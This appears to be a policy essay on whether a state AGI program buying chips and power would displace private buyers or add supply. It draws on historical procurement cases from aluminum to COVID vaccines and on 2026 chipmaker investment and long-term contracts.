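A displaced share of 70 percent is based on the assumption that the state only buys finished data centers. In past shortages, the US government often also backed new factories, signed contracts lasting decades, found substitutes, and ordered suppliers to serve it before other customers. Five programs between 1942 and 2021 used different mixtures of these methods, and other buyers fared very differently under them. The comparison is rough, because people tend to remember the programs that succeeded, and officials recorded what they obtained more carefully than what everyone else went without.

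### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon. When the first ones went on sale in the early 1960s, they were not in short supply, because hardly anyone outside the government wanted them. According to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), many cost more than $100, which was too expensive for industrial and consumer products. But the military badly needed light, reliable electronics. A 1952 study had found that vacuum tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily.

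Two government decisions moved integrated circuits into large-scale production, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). In 1962, NASA announced it would use them in Apollo's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* puts Apollo's purchases at 200,000 circuits for $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. By 1965, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer.

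The table gives American sales in millions of dollars. The government figures for the first three years are estimates.

| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share | Everyone else's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
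| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Other buyers' spending rose from almost nothing to $197 million a year while the government's purchases kept growing. They also got far more for each dollar. Electronics World reported that by late 1965 an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a simple circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. So probably almost none of the government's orders came at other buyers' expense. The orders may even have increased the number of circuits other buyers got, because manufacturers learned to make them cheaply while filling military contracts.

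High prices for the first units made it worthwhile for companies to enter the business, and the government paid them in installments before delivery. It also wanted a second company to be able to make each product, so manufacturers had to share some of their know-how. By 1964, Texas Instruments and Fairchild together had half the market, Motorola and Westinghouse had almost 20 percent, and about twenty other companies competed for the rest.

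The government had much less influence over the chip industry once private customers were buying more than it did. In 1980, the Defense Department chose the first contractors for a program to develop very fast military chips. Intel refused to take part, and several other commercial manufacturers did not bid because the chips were so specialized and the department might restrict their sale. By 1988, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit boards with the new chips. A state AGI program with an Apollo-sized budget would start with about a fifth of combined AI spending, a smaller share than the government still had of the chip market in 1968.

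### Aluminum during the Korean War

Aluminum was already scarce in the United States when the Korean War began in June 1950, and the military then needed much more of it. Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser smelted nearly all of the country's supply. The most detailed account of what followed comes from an antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957), which sets out facts the government and Alcoa had agreed on.

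The government started by rationing. Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September to speed up mobilization. The act gave the president broad powers to put some contracts ahead of others, allocate materials and requisition equipment, as Bell describes in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*. The first rules took effect ten days after the act passed. They put defense needs first and divided what was left among other buyers in proportion to their purchases in the first half of 1950, which favored established customers over new ones. From mid-1951 to mid-1953, officials also set production schedules for the smelters.

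Price controls kept the cost of basic aluminum between 18 and 19.5 cents a pound. Buyers could not get enough aluminum even though its price rose little, as with TSMC's wafers today. In January 1952, President Truman, trying to head off a strike, called aluminum a key defense material that was still in short supply (Truman Library, 1952).

Reopening idle plants was the quickest way to get more aluminum. In November 1950, Alcoa agreed to restart smelters in North Carolina and New York that could make 158 million pounds a year. The government promised to buy about four years' output and to cover the extra cost of expensive electricity.

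For new smelters, the government offered a tax break and a purchase guarantee. The tax break let a company write off most of a plant's cost, commonly 80 to 85 percent, over five years. For example, the owner of a $100 million plant might normally deduct $5 million a year for 20 years. If 80 percent of the cost qualified for the tax break, the owner could instead deduct $17 million a year for the first five years and $1 million a year for the next fifteen. At a 50 percent tax rate, the owner would pay $6 million less tax in each of the first five years and $2 million more in each of the next fifteen. Total tax would be the same, but at 5 percent interest the delay would be worth almost $10 million.

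Under the guarantee, a company built a smelter with its own money, and the government agreed to buy up to five years' output at the going price if the company couldn't sell or use it. In return, the government could claim any of the metal during those years. The company also had to offer a large part of the rest to independent manufacturers that had no smelters.

| Company | New capacity under the contracts, million pounds a year | Output covered, million pounds | Produced by September 1955, million pounds |
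|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 410 | 2,050 | 1,019 |
| Reynolds | 360 | 1,800 | 754 |
| Kaiser | 456 | 2,282 | 1,017 |
| Total | 1,226 | 6,132 | 2,790 |

At 18 cents a pound, the guarantees covered about $1.1 billion of aluminum. The government would have had to spend that much only if the companies had found no other use for any of the metal.

The earliest contracts took effect in December 1950. The first new capacity opened in 1952, and more followed in 1953 and 1954. By September 1955, plants built with government help, including one that Anaconda built with only the tax break, made up more than 40 percent of American smelting capacity. The contracts also expanded the supply of ore and power. Alcoa and Reynolds added bauxite mines and plants to refine the ore, and all three companies built their own power stations, so the new smelters did not have to wait for outside suppliers.

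Richard S. Reynolds Jr., who ran Reynolds, thought the government had done too little, too late. TIME reported that he complained to a House subcommittee that officials had cut his company's expansion from 150,000 tons a year to 100,000. He was probably right that the expansion was too small, because later contracts brought the total to 180,000 tons. But much of the new capacity opened near or after the armistice of July 1953, and for ten months from that December, sellers had more aluminum than buyers wanted. A guaranteed buyer during such a slump gives a supplier less reason to wait before building.

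Producers would probably have built some of these smelters anyway, but later. After the government closed the program in September 1955, the existing producers planned to add another 1.1 billion pounds of annual capacity by 1958 without government help. Ford signed a ten-year contract to buy aluminum from one of the new Reynolds smelters, so a private customer was now filling part of the government's former role. The share of the wartime program's capacity that would not otherwise have existed was therefore high in 1954 but must have shrunk over time.

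The guarantee also failed to bring in smaller companies. Apex, which made aluminum from scrap, gave up a planned $85 million project because selling aluminum at 18 cents a pound would not cover the cost of a new smelter. It asked the government to pay its costs plus a fair profit, but the government refused. Wheland, a machinery maker worth $3.1 million, could not raise the money for a project of similar cost. A promise to buy at the market price worked for large producers that expected to make a profit at that price, but it did little for new companies with higher costs or weak credit.

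Civilian buyers eventually got much of the benefit of the new aluminum smelters. The rationing that had taken aluminum away from them ended in 1953. In 1956, the government was giving up some of its right to claim metal from the smelters, because it had met its minimum target for the military stockpile and private demand was strong.

### Power for uranium enrichment

In August 1952, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran U.S. nuclear weapons production, picked a site in southern Ohio for a new uranium enrichment plant, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*. The plant would need more electricity than New York City used. TIME reported that 15 power companies "jumped at the chance" when the AEC asked them to supply it together, though the job had seemed too big for private industry.

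The companies founded the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1, and two weeks later it signed a 25-year agreement with the AEC. They put in $20 million and planned to borrow another $420 million from banks, insurers and pension funds, mostly at 3.75 percent interest. Lenders were willing to provide about 95 percent of the money for a company with no history and one main customer, presumably because that customer was the US government.

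The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, which together could generate about 2.4 gigawatts. According to OVEC, they were the largest power plants that private industry had ever built. Ten of their eleven generating units started up in 1955 and the last in 1956, so the first power came within about three years of the contract. The enrichment plant was finished at nearly the same time. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nineteenth Semiannual Report of the Commission to the Congress, January 1956* described the plant's last building as almost complete and the project as ahead of schedule.

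The new power plants opened as the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) new demand arrived, so the AEC did not have to take 1.8 gigawatts from households and factories for long, if at all. The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation planned to sell the remaining power to private customers. The AEC therefore probably took only a small share of its electricity from other users.

Building and running the nuclear weapons complex also took large amounts of metal and electricity. *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes, quotes Richard Rhodes's estimate that construction took more than 11 percent of a year's American nickel production and 34 percent of the year's stainless steel. By 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission used 6.7 percent of the country's electricity. The same share today would be more than 30 gigawatts of constant demand. A government can add to the supply of one input while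 taking others from private buyers, which a count of new power plants would not show.

In 1955, the AEC abandoned a power contract with the Mississippi Valley Generating Company after Memphis decided to build its own power plant. The AEC's general counsel at first considered the contract a valid obligation but later found a possible conflict of interest in the negotiations. The AEC then refused to honor the contract, and the company sued for $3.5 million. By contrast, the government renewed its agreement with OVEC after the original 25 years and gave 31 months' notice before ending it in 2003.

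The plants are still running. Tomich (2025), in *Two 1950s coal plants defy financial gravity along the Ohio River*, reported that they carried nearly $1 billion of debt and that their owners had agreed to operate them until 2040. Ohio manufacturers estimated that a subsidy for the plants had cost the state's electricity customers almost $600 million before it ended in August 2025. Most of this expense comes from the owners' later decisions rather than the original contract. Several years after the government stopped buying the plants' power, the owners chose to spend more than $1 billion on pollution controls and extended their own agreement to pay for them.

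### Treasury silver in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project got around a copper shortage by borrowing silver from the Treasury, without building anything to produce more copper. Its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used huge electromagnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium. Early plans called for 5,000 tons of copper for the magnets' windings, but strikes and other war production had made copper scarce. An Army colonel asked the Treasury for the silver in August 1942.

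Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had plenty in its vaults. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* puts the Treasury's silver loan at 14,700 tons. Given silver's greater density and better conductivity, the loan replaced roughly 13,000 tons of copper, which remained available to other manufacturers. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted the bars and cast them into magnet coils and connecting pieces from October 1942 to September 1944. They started about four months before workers broke ground on the Y-12 plant.

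The Army returned all but 67 tons of the silver after the war, and Y-12 kept using the rest until 1970 to produce isotopes for medical research. The loan displaced almost nobody because the silver was sitting unused and could do the same job as copper with only a modest change to the design. Labor had no such substitute, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a constant shortage of workers skilled enough to build Y-12.

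### COVID-19 vaccines and the Tepezza shortage

Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly, paid for extra manufacturing capacity and for production before regulators had authorized any vaccine. But new factories could not open soon enough to meet all of its needs in late 2020, so the government also used priority orders under the Defense Production Act, which had supported the aluminum expansion 70 years earlier.

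One of those orders went to Catalent, a contract manufacturer that was due to produce Tepezza for Horizon Therapeutics at its vial-filling plant in Bloomington, Indiana. According to Horizon, Catalent canceled "previously guaranteed and contracted" production slots in December 2020. Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed* reported that Horizon expected to run short by the end of that month. According to S&P Global, Moderna's vaccine took Tepezza's place.

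Horizon Therapeutics sold $820 million worth of Tepezza in 2020 and had reserved production slots at Catalent in advance, but the law required Catalent to serve the government first. Tepezza was the only drug the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for thyroid eye disease. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 people had been taking it in the third quarter of 2020 and that some may have gone without it for more than four months. Horizon also planned to delay two clinical trials.

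The shortage ended in April 2021, while vaccine production continued. Horizon Therapeutics got FDA permission to make more of the drug in each production slot. Like the busiest aircraft plants in the Second World War, it had found a way under pressure to produce more with existing equipment. The displacement therefore ended sooner than if Horizon had needed to wait for a new factory, but patients had already missed months of treatment.

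Vaccinating people earlier in a pandemic may well have been worth that loss. A state AGI program would have to justify similar losses, and it would be harder to identify who bore them. The order to Catalent stopped production of one drug with a known number of patients, whereas an order to Nvidia could delay deliveries to hundreds of companies by different amounts.

### Whether AI chips meet the conditions for addition

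Government orders increased supply when someone had committed to building new plants, when equipment or materials were idle, or when the industry was new and many companies could enter it. The AI chip industry meets these conditions poorly in 2026.

A state AGI program would most obviously lack idle capacity to draw on, since TSMC and the memory makers have almost none. The nearest equivalent to Alcoa's closed smelters was Nvidia's stock of H200s, which American customers no longer much wanted. The Treasury's silver has no equivalent, because the government's own supercomputers are comparatively small and already in use.

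Chip designers can use somewhat less of a scarce input, as SK hynix's customers have considered doing with shorter memory stacks. But a chip with less memory runs many AI models more slowly, whereas Y-12's magnets worked as well with silver as they would have with copper.

A state might add more capacity by accepting chips that private buyers avoid. In the late 1950s, the American military paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, and it later bought integrated circuits when nobody else would. Samsung and Intel want to compete with TSMC in advanced manufacturing. If either had production lines that customers distrusted or found too costly, a government could buy the chips from those lines without taking many wafers from AI companies. These chips would be slower or more expensive, and they would still need scarce memory. Bringing in a second manufacturer would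 also take longer than it did in the 1960s, because engineers have to redesign a modern chip before another company can make it.

Long contracts helped when suppliers needed a dependable customer. Many private companies now offer to be that customer and are already reserving wafers and memory years ahead. A similar state commitment would lead to new fabs only if it covered years or risks that private buyers would not. It would therefore probably change less than the aluminum guarantees did in 1951.

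The US government also controls less of the supply chain than it did during the Korean War. The refineries, power stations and smelters it helped expand then were in the United States, although some of the ore came from Suriname and Jamaica. Most advanced wafers now come from Taiwan and most high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, so even chips made at a new fab in Arizona would depend largely on foreign memory. The government can sign contracts with foreign suppliers, but it cannot compel them as it did Catalent.

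A chip program that copied the aluminum program would probably displace other buyers first and add capacity later. If it began in early 2027, most new fabs would open between 2029 and 2031. Private companies would have to wait until then for the extra chips, which might arrive just as demand was falling, as some of the aluminum did.

### Whether power meets them

Electric power meets more of the conditions. Some plants, such as closed reactors, are idle, and the government owns land and a power company. Generators can run on gas, coal, or uranium, or work alongside batteries, so a shortage of one kind of equipment would not necessarily stop every project.

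The OVEC agreement is also a realistic model for a state program, because it left construction and borrowing to private companies. Its 25-year term was long enough for lenders to finance almost the whole project, whereas PJM's planned contracts would last at most 15 years. With a contract like OVEC's, a state AGI program could have power plants built for its own data centers and would not have to outbid existing customers for electricity.

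A state AGI program could not count on building power plants as quickly as OVEC did. OVEC's first units were running within about three years, while GE Vernova's orders and reservations for gas turbines now cover about four years of output. If the program got its turbines sooner by taking another buyer's place, it would lose part of the advantage of building its own plants. OVEC's customer also had a fixed site and a known demand for power, whereas many data center developers still change their minds about both.

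New power plants would at least remain useful if the program ended early. OVEC's owners have sold its power for more than twenty years since the government left, though often at a loss. Demand from AI may now help them. Tomich reported that Indiana Michigan Power, which buys some of OVEC's electricity, told Indiana regulators that the state needed the old plants because large new customers, mostly data centers, were starting to connect. The regulators approved its plan.

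## Whether a state guarantee would make suppliers build more

Long contracts got smelters and power plants built when suppliers had no other reliable customer. People who expect a state AGI program to add computing power think that fear of a slump now holds chipmakers back similarly, and that a government could take over the risk. Chipmakers did budget cautiously, but private customers have since taken over much of the risk, which leaves less for a government to do.

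### What chipmakers spent as the boom began

TSMC spent $30 billion on fabs and equipment in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage. Evertiq's *TSMC earmarks $40+ billion for manufacturing expansion* (2022) reported that the company planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion in 2022. TSMC spent about $36 billion that year, then cut back further. In the table, the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and those for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from multiyear totals that executives gave on the same call.

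| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30 billion | |
| 2022 | about $36 billion | +20% |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | −16% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | +52% at the midpoint |

TSMC cut its investment during the first two years of the AI boom. Its investment budget for 2026 started at $52 billion to $56 billion, and TSMC raised it in July. In October the company raised its sales forecast again but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan.

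The recent spending increases will add fewer wafers than the dollar amounts suggest. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that 2-nanometer capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometer capacity, and that the generation after 2-nanometer will cost even more.

TSMC could easily pay to build more. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to 张, and in the third quarter its business brought in twice as much cash as it invested. It invested a little over half its revenue in 2021 and has budgeted about 35 percent of expected revenue for this year, though some of that drop reflects higher prices and profits.

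The memory makers had a better reason for cutting investment in 2023 and 2024 because, according to CNAS, they were losing money on memory at the time. They are now very profitable. In August, S&P Global (2026) reported that SK hynix had raised its 2026 investment budget to the high 40 trillions of won, or roughly $36 billion. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was more than 80 trillion won, calculated from the revenue and margin in Hsiao (2026).

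Much of the memory makers' profit is going to shareholders. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) puts SK hynix's dividends and share buybacks this year at 90 trillion won or more, nearly twice its investment budget. Lichtenberg's *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026) reports that Micron plans to invest $45 billion in its 2027 fiscal year and that Bank of America expects the company to spend another $31.7 billion buying back shares.

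A company that returns this much cash to shareholders either fears that more factories would lose money or can't build them any faster. A guarantee would help only if the company fears losses. Both explanations are probably partly true, and their importance differs between TSMC and the memory makers.

### Ben Thompson's case for a rival

In January, TSMC's C. C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52 billion to $56 billion without care would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure." He had spent three or four months questioning his customers, and their customers, about that demand. By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to check how far along American data centers were and whether they had power.

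Ben Thompson built on those remarks in *TSMC Risk*, published the same month in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. A contract chipmaker spends most of its money on plant and equipment, and those costs don't fall when orders do. Spare capacity also weakens its prices for years. TSMC therefore has good reason to build too little, which shifts the risk to the hyperscalers, who lose sales when they have too few chips. That loss is harder to see than an empty fab, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

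Thompson concludes that it is useless for the hyperscalers to ask TSMC to build more, because TSMC has already declined to accept that risk. Only competition would change its mind. If Samsung or Intel could make equally good chips, TSMC would have to worry about losing customers for good, and the rival's fabs would also add capacity. But customers avoid both companies because it takes years to get a chip working on a new manufacturing process, and the chip may turn out worse.

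David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, took a similar view of TSMC's incentives. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, he predicted that TSMC would build less 2-nanometer capacity than Nvidia and the other chip designers had requested.

Events since January fit Thompson's account of the problem better than his claim that there is only one solution. Customers had already booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, so Cahn's prediction has held up. But TSMC then raised its 2026 budget by $8 billion, while demand kept growing and no equal competitor was expected. Its planned increase of about 52 percent is still smaller than the hyperscalers' recent spending growth of about 70 percent a year.

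There are also signs that TSMC is thinking about competition, even from a would-be rival that has not made any chips. In October, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He was discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories, and said TSMC might use some of Terafab's capacity, but only if TSMC ran the plant. If the talks ended with TSMC operating Terafab, however, the fabs might add capacity without providing the competition Thompson wants.

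### One fab, with and without a guarantee

Suppose a supplier is considering a fab that would gain $15 billion over its lifetime if the AI boom lasts and lose $25 billion in a slump. If the supplier puts the risk of a slump at 40 percent, the expected result is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 25, or a loss of $1 billion, so it doesn't build.

Now the state promises to cover $10 billion of the loss. The supplier loses only $15 billion in a slump, and its expected result becomes a gain of $3 billion. The state pays $10 billion in a slump and nothing otherwise, so the guarantee costs it $4 billion on average.

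If the supplier puts the risk at 30 percent, the fab is worth $3 billion without state help, so the supplier builds it anyway. The same guarantee then costs the state $3 billion on average and adds no chips.

| Supplier's estimate of slump risk | Expected result without guarantee | Expected result with guarantee | Effect of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +$3 billion | +$6 billion | None, since the supplier builds anyway |
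| 40% | −$1 billion | +$3 billion | The supplier builds |
| 55% | −$7 billion | −$1.5 billion | None, since the supplier still refuses |

The guarantee changes the decision only if the supplier's estimate falls in the narrow range between 37.5 and 50 percent. The government can't see that estimate, and a supplier that privately expects the boom to last has an incentive to say it is nervous to get the guarantee.

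Suppose the government guarantees ten fabs and would owe $10 billion on each in a slump, which it thinks has a 40 percent chance of happening. Six of the ten suppliers are more optimistic and would have built anyway, so the guarantee adds only four fabs. The expected cost is $40 billion, or $10 billion per added fab. The actual cost would be either zero or $100 billion, because a slump would hit all ten fabs at once.

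A grant of $4 billion would cost the state the same on average as the guarantee at 40 percent risk, and it would also raise the supplier's expected result to $3 billion. But the supplier would keep the grant even in a boom, when it needs no help. With a guarantee, the state pays only in a slump, and if it pays by buying chips, it at least gets the chips.

The example also assumes that the supplier has to decide now. If it could wait a year, find out whether the boom will last, and build only if it does, waiting would be worth 0.6 × $15 billion, or $9 billion, next year. That is about $8.2 billion today at 10 percent interest, well above the $3 billion it expects from building now with the guarantee. To make building now the better choice, the state would have to cover about $23 billion of the $25 billion loss.

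Thompson's rival matters here because the supplier could lose the business to it by waiting. If the supplier put the chance of that above about 63 percent, the $10 billion guarantee would be enough to get the fab built. At a 30 percent risk of a slump, a slightly greater threat from the rival would get it built without public money. At a 40 percent risk of a slump, competition alone would not be enough, however strong, because the fab would be expected to lose money.

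So a guarantee of a given size should work better on a memory maker than on TSMC. It might work best on a company such as Intel or Samsung that wants to win TSMC's customers. A guaranteed fab there would add capacity, and if its chips were good enough, TSMC might also build more in response.

A guarantee alone does not ensure that the state's AGI program gets chips. If the boom lasts, private customers will buy the fab's whole output. The state could add a right to buy some of the chips, as it did with aluminum, and those chips would come from a fab that might not have been built without the guarantee.

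### Promises that private customers already make

Memory makers have been signing contracts with customers that work much like the guarantee in the example. Micron had signed 16 of them by June. They run for five years, from 2026 to 2030, and are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay for the agreed amount of memory even if it doesn't want it. Four hyperscalers have signed, along with smaller technology companies and nine automotive suppliers.

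Each of Micron's contracts sets a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum is close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron says that at the minimum price, its gross margin would still be higher than the quarterly peak of earlier booms, which was in the low 60s percent. Customers have backed the contracts with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit.

In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that these agreements give Micron at least $100 billion in legally enforceable revenue. That is more than the roughly $72 billion it plans to invest in fiscal 2026 and 2027 combined, though part of the revenue will go to running the factories. The minimum is only about 12 percent of Micron's five-year revenue at its recent rate of sales. In a slump, the contracts would probably keep the company financially healthy, but they would not keep all of its new production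 lines in use.

SK hynix has signed similar agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years. The contracts include deposits, and some customers have asked for longer terms, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. Prices follow the market within an agreed range. In July, the company said it saw little danger of oversupply because it was expanding to meet confirmed demand, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*.

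Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 percent of its memory capacity under long contracts. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) describes them as rolling agreements in which the two sides add another year each year, so that about five years always remain. A year earlier, contracts typically lasted three years. Samsung's contracts include prepayments and a minimum price for ordinary memory.

These agreements are strong evidence against the idea that memory makers need a government to share their risk. They also seem to have changed investment. In March, Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron would invest more than $25 billion this fiscal year, compared with the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and that the expense had overshadowed a generally good forecast. In June, Micron announced the contracts along with a higher budget,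 and its shares jumped. Excellent results helped lift the shares, but investors probably also accept a new fab more readily when customers have already promised to pay for some of its output.

Customers have offered similar protection elsewhere in the supply chain. Cahn found that makers of generators, cooling systems and transformers doubted that such large orders would last, so cloud companies were promising to buy several years of their output. Developers would start building a data center only once a cloud company had signed a lease for 15 or 20 years.

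The private contracts leave two gaps that a state might fill. The first is the period after the contracts end. Micron expects its second Idaho fab to start operating in late 2028, so contracts that end in 2030 would cover only about two years of its output. A government promise to buy from 2031 to 2038 would cover years that few private buyers have been willing to cover so far, although Samsung's rolling contracts may gradually extend into those years.

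The other gap is that an AI lab that signs a five-year contract may be unable to pay in the same slump the contract is supposed to protect the supplier against. Cash deposits help, but Micron's $22 billion is less than a quarter of the minimum revenue its customers have promised. In a slump, the US government would be a safer customer than a lab that depends on new investment, though not obviously safer than Microsoft.

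TSMC's executives say they plan capacity with customers two to three years ahead, and Wei relies more on questioning buyers than on taking their deposits. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records that TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona in July, bringing the total to $265 billion. When an analyst asked about the timetable, Wei said it would "depend on the market situation." Huang declined to give a three-year budget, although TSMC had given one in 2021. A state guarantee could therefore change more at TSMC than at the memory makers, if TSMC wanted one.

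### Limits that money does not remove

Even a supplier that doesn't fear a slump needs clean rooms, machines and workers, and Lichtenberg reports that labor is short. Micron has customers, cash and $18 billion in deposits, and it has already brought forward its second Idaho fab, yet it expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2027. At current prices, it would have had a strong reason to open the fab in 2027 if it could easily have done so.

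In July, TSMC's Huang said that the company had planned ahead with its toolmakers and foresaw no equipment bottlenecks. Three months later, he described equipment supply as tight, while again stressing the early planning. Both statements could be accurate for TSMC, since toolmakers have good reason to look after their largest customers. A smaller chipmaker with a new state guarantee might have to wait much longer for its machines.

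If chipmaking machines stay scarce, a fab built under a state guarantee may only get machines that another chipmaker would have used. To avoid this, the guarantee would have to extend to ASML and other toolmakers early enough for them to expand too. They also fear overbuilding, and they have the added problem that chipmakers stop buying machines well before they stop making chips.

Trained engineers are harder to add by contract. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction around the world, and it needs experienced people to start up each one. Wei says that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts." This is a reason to expect little from a guarantee before 2029, but it is a weaker objection to a guarantee for the early 2030s, because a company confident of orders in 2032 can start training people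 and reserving machines now.

### What Washington has offered so far

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the main American program for chip factories, provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing and a tax credit for 25 percent of what a company invested in a factory. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025, making it worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion factory. The funding and the credit reduce the cost of building, but they don't guarantee the company a customer.

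CHIPS Act support has probably done more to move fabs to the United States than to increase their number worldwide. TSMC said in January that it bases decisions about overseas plants on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support." It expects fabs abroad to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years, so the subsidy largely makes up for higher American costs. If TSMC would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan, building it in the United States does not increase the number of fabs worldwide.

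The grants are also small compared with what companies now plan to invest. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion was about a tenth of its planned investment in Arizona when it signed the agreement in 2024, and is about 2.5 percent of the $265 billion now planned. TSMC expanded the plan twice without another such grant, although the tax credit grew and threats of chip tariffs gave it a different reason to build in America.

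The federal government can attach conditions to its funding. Micron's agreements include two-year restrictions on some uses of its cash, which expire on December 9, 2026. The company says it will then return all its excess cash to shareholders. A new guarantee could require a supplier to invest more before buying back shares. Such a requirement would help if the supplier is holding back out of fear, but would do very little if it is already building as fast as it can.

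In August 2025, the government went further and took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already committed most of the money, which came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. The deal gave Intel the money sooner and with fewer conditions.

Thompson argues that Intel most needs large outside customers, and owning part of Intel does not oblige the government to become one. A commitment to buy Intel's chips for several years would address that problem directly, and a state AGI program would be one of the few buyers with a reason to accept chips somewhat worse than TSMC's. But if the chips were too slow or arrived late, the government would have paid for capacity that added little useful AI compute.

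OpenAI has asked for several kinds of public support, which would have different effects. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending the 35 percent tax credit to AI data centers, AI server makers, and grid equipment such as transformers. A credit for transformer factories would support supply, but a credit for data centers would mainly help their owners bid for chips. As long as chipmakers can hardly increase output, much of that money would go toward higher chip prices.

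The following month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips. After an angry reaction, she said she had chosen the wrong word. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip fabs. He also thought it could make sense for governments to build their own computing reserve or buy large amounts of computing power.

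Of these ideas, guarantees for fabs have the strongest case for adding supply. But TSMC and the memory makers have plenty of cash, so they don't need guaranteed loans. Such loans would help Intel or a new company more. Public purchases of computing power, like any other large order, would mostly displace other buyers until suppliers could expand.

### A promise that has to survive Congress

A guarantee for the 2030s depends on officials not yet elected. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and federal law bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not approved. Multiyear defense contracts normally last no more than five years. Federal contracts also usually let the government cancel when it no longer wants the goods. If it cancels, it pays the supplier's costs so far but not the profit the supplier had expected.

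The promise is harder to believe because the government would have to pay in a slump, just after AI had fallen short of expectations and when tax revenue was probably falling. Congress would have to approve billions of dollars for chips that no company wanted. The government honored its 25-year power agreement with OVEC but refused to honor the Mississippi Valley contract soon after signing it.

A new administration can change the terms even of funding that Congress has approved. Intel won grants under one administration, but the next paid out the remainder in exchange for shares in the company. Intel accepted the deal, and its managers may have preferred it. Another supplier could still reasonably conclude that a change of president might alter the terms of a U.S. government commitment.

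A doubtful promise can still have some effect. In the fab example, suppose the supplier thinks there is only a 50% chance that the state will pay. The $10 billion guarantee is then worth $5 billion in a slump, and the expected gain from building falls from $3 billion to $1 billion. A supplier that has to decide now would still build, but one that can wait would have even more reason to wait.

Congress could make the promise more believable by setting the money aside at the start, as Micron's customers did with their deposits. It could give an agency the full $10 billion for each fab to hold in a separate account until the guarantee expires. That would tie up a lot of money, most of which the government might never spend, but to break the promise, a later Congress would have to take the money back openly instead of failing to provide it.

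Loan guarantees are easier to make credible. Under a 1990 law, Congress sets aside only the expected loss when an agency backs a loan, and the Treasury has standing authority to pay any loss beyond that. For a guarantee like the one in the example, Congress would approve about $4 billion, and the lender could rely on the Treasury to cover guaranteed losses above that amount. But the suppliers best able to make AI chips have little need to borrow.

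### If private money runs short

All of this would matter more if private buyers were about to run out of money. By June, the largest hyperscalers' investment was already catching up with their cash from operations, so they increasingly depend on borrowing. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures.

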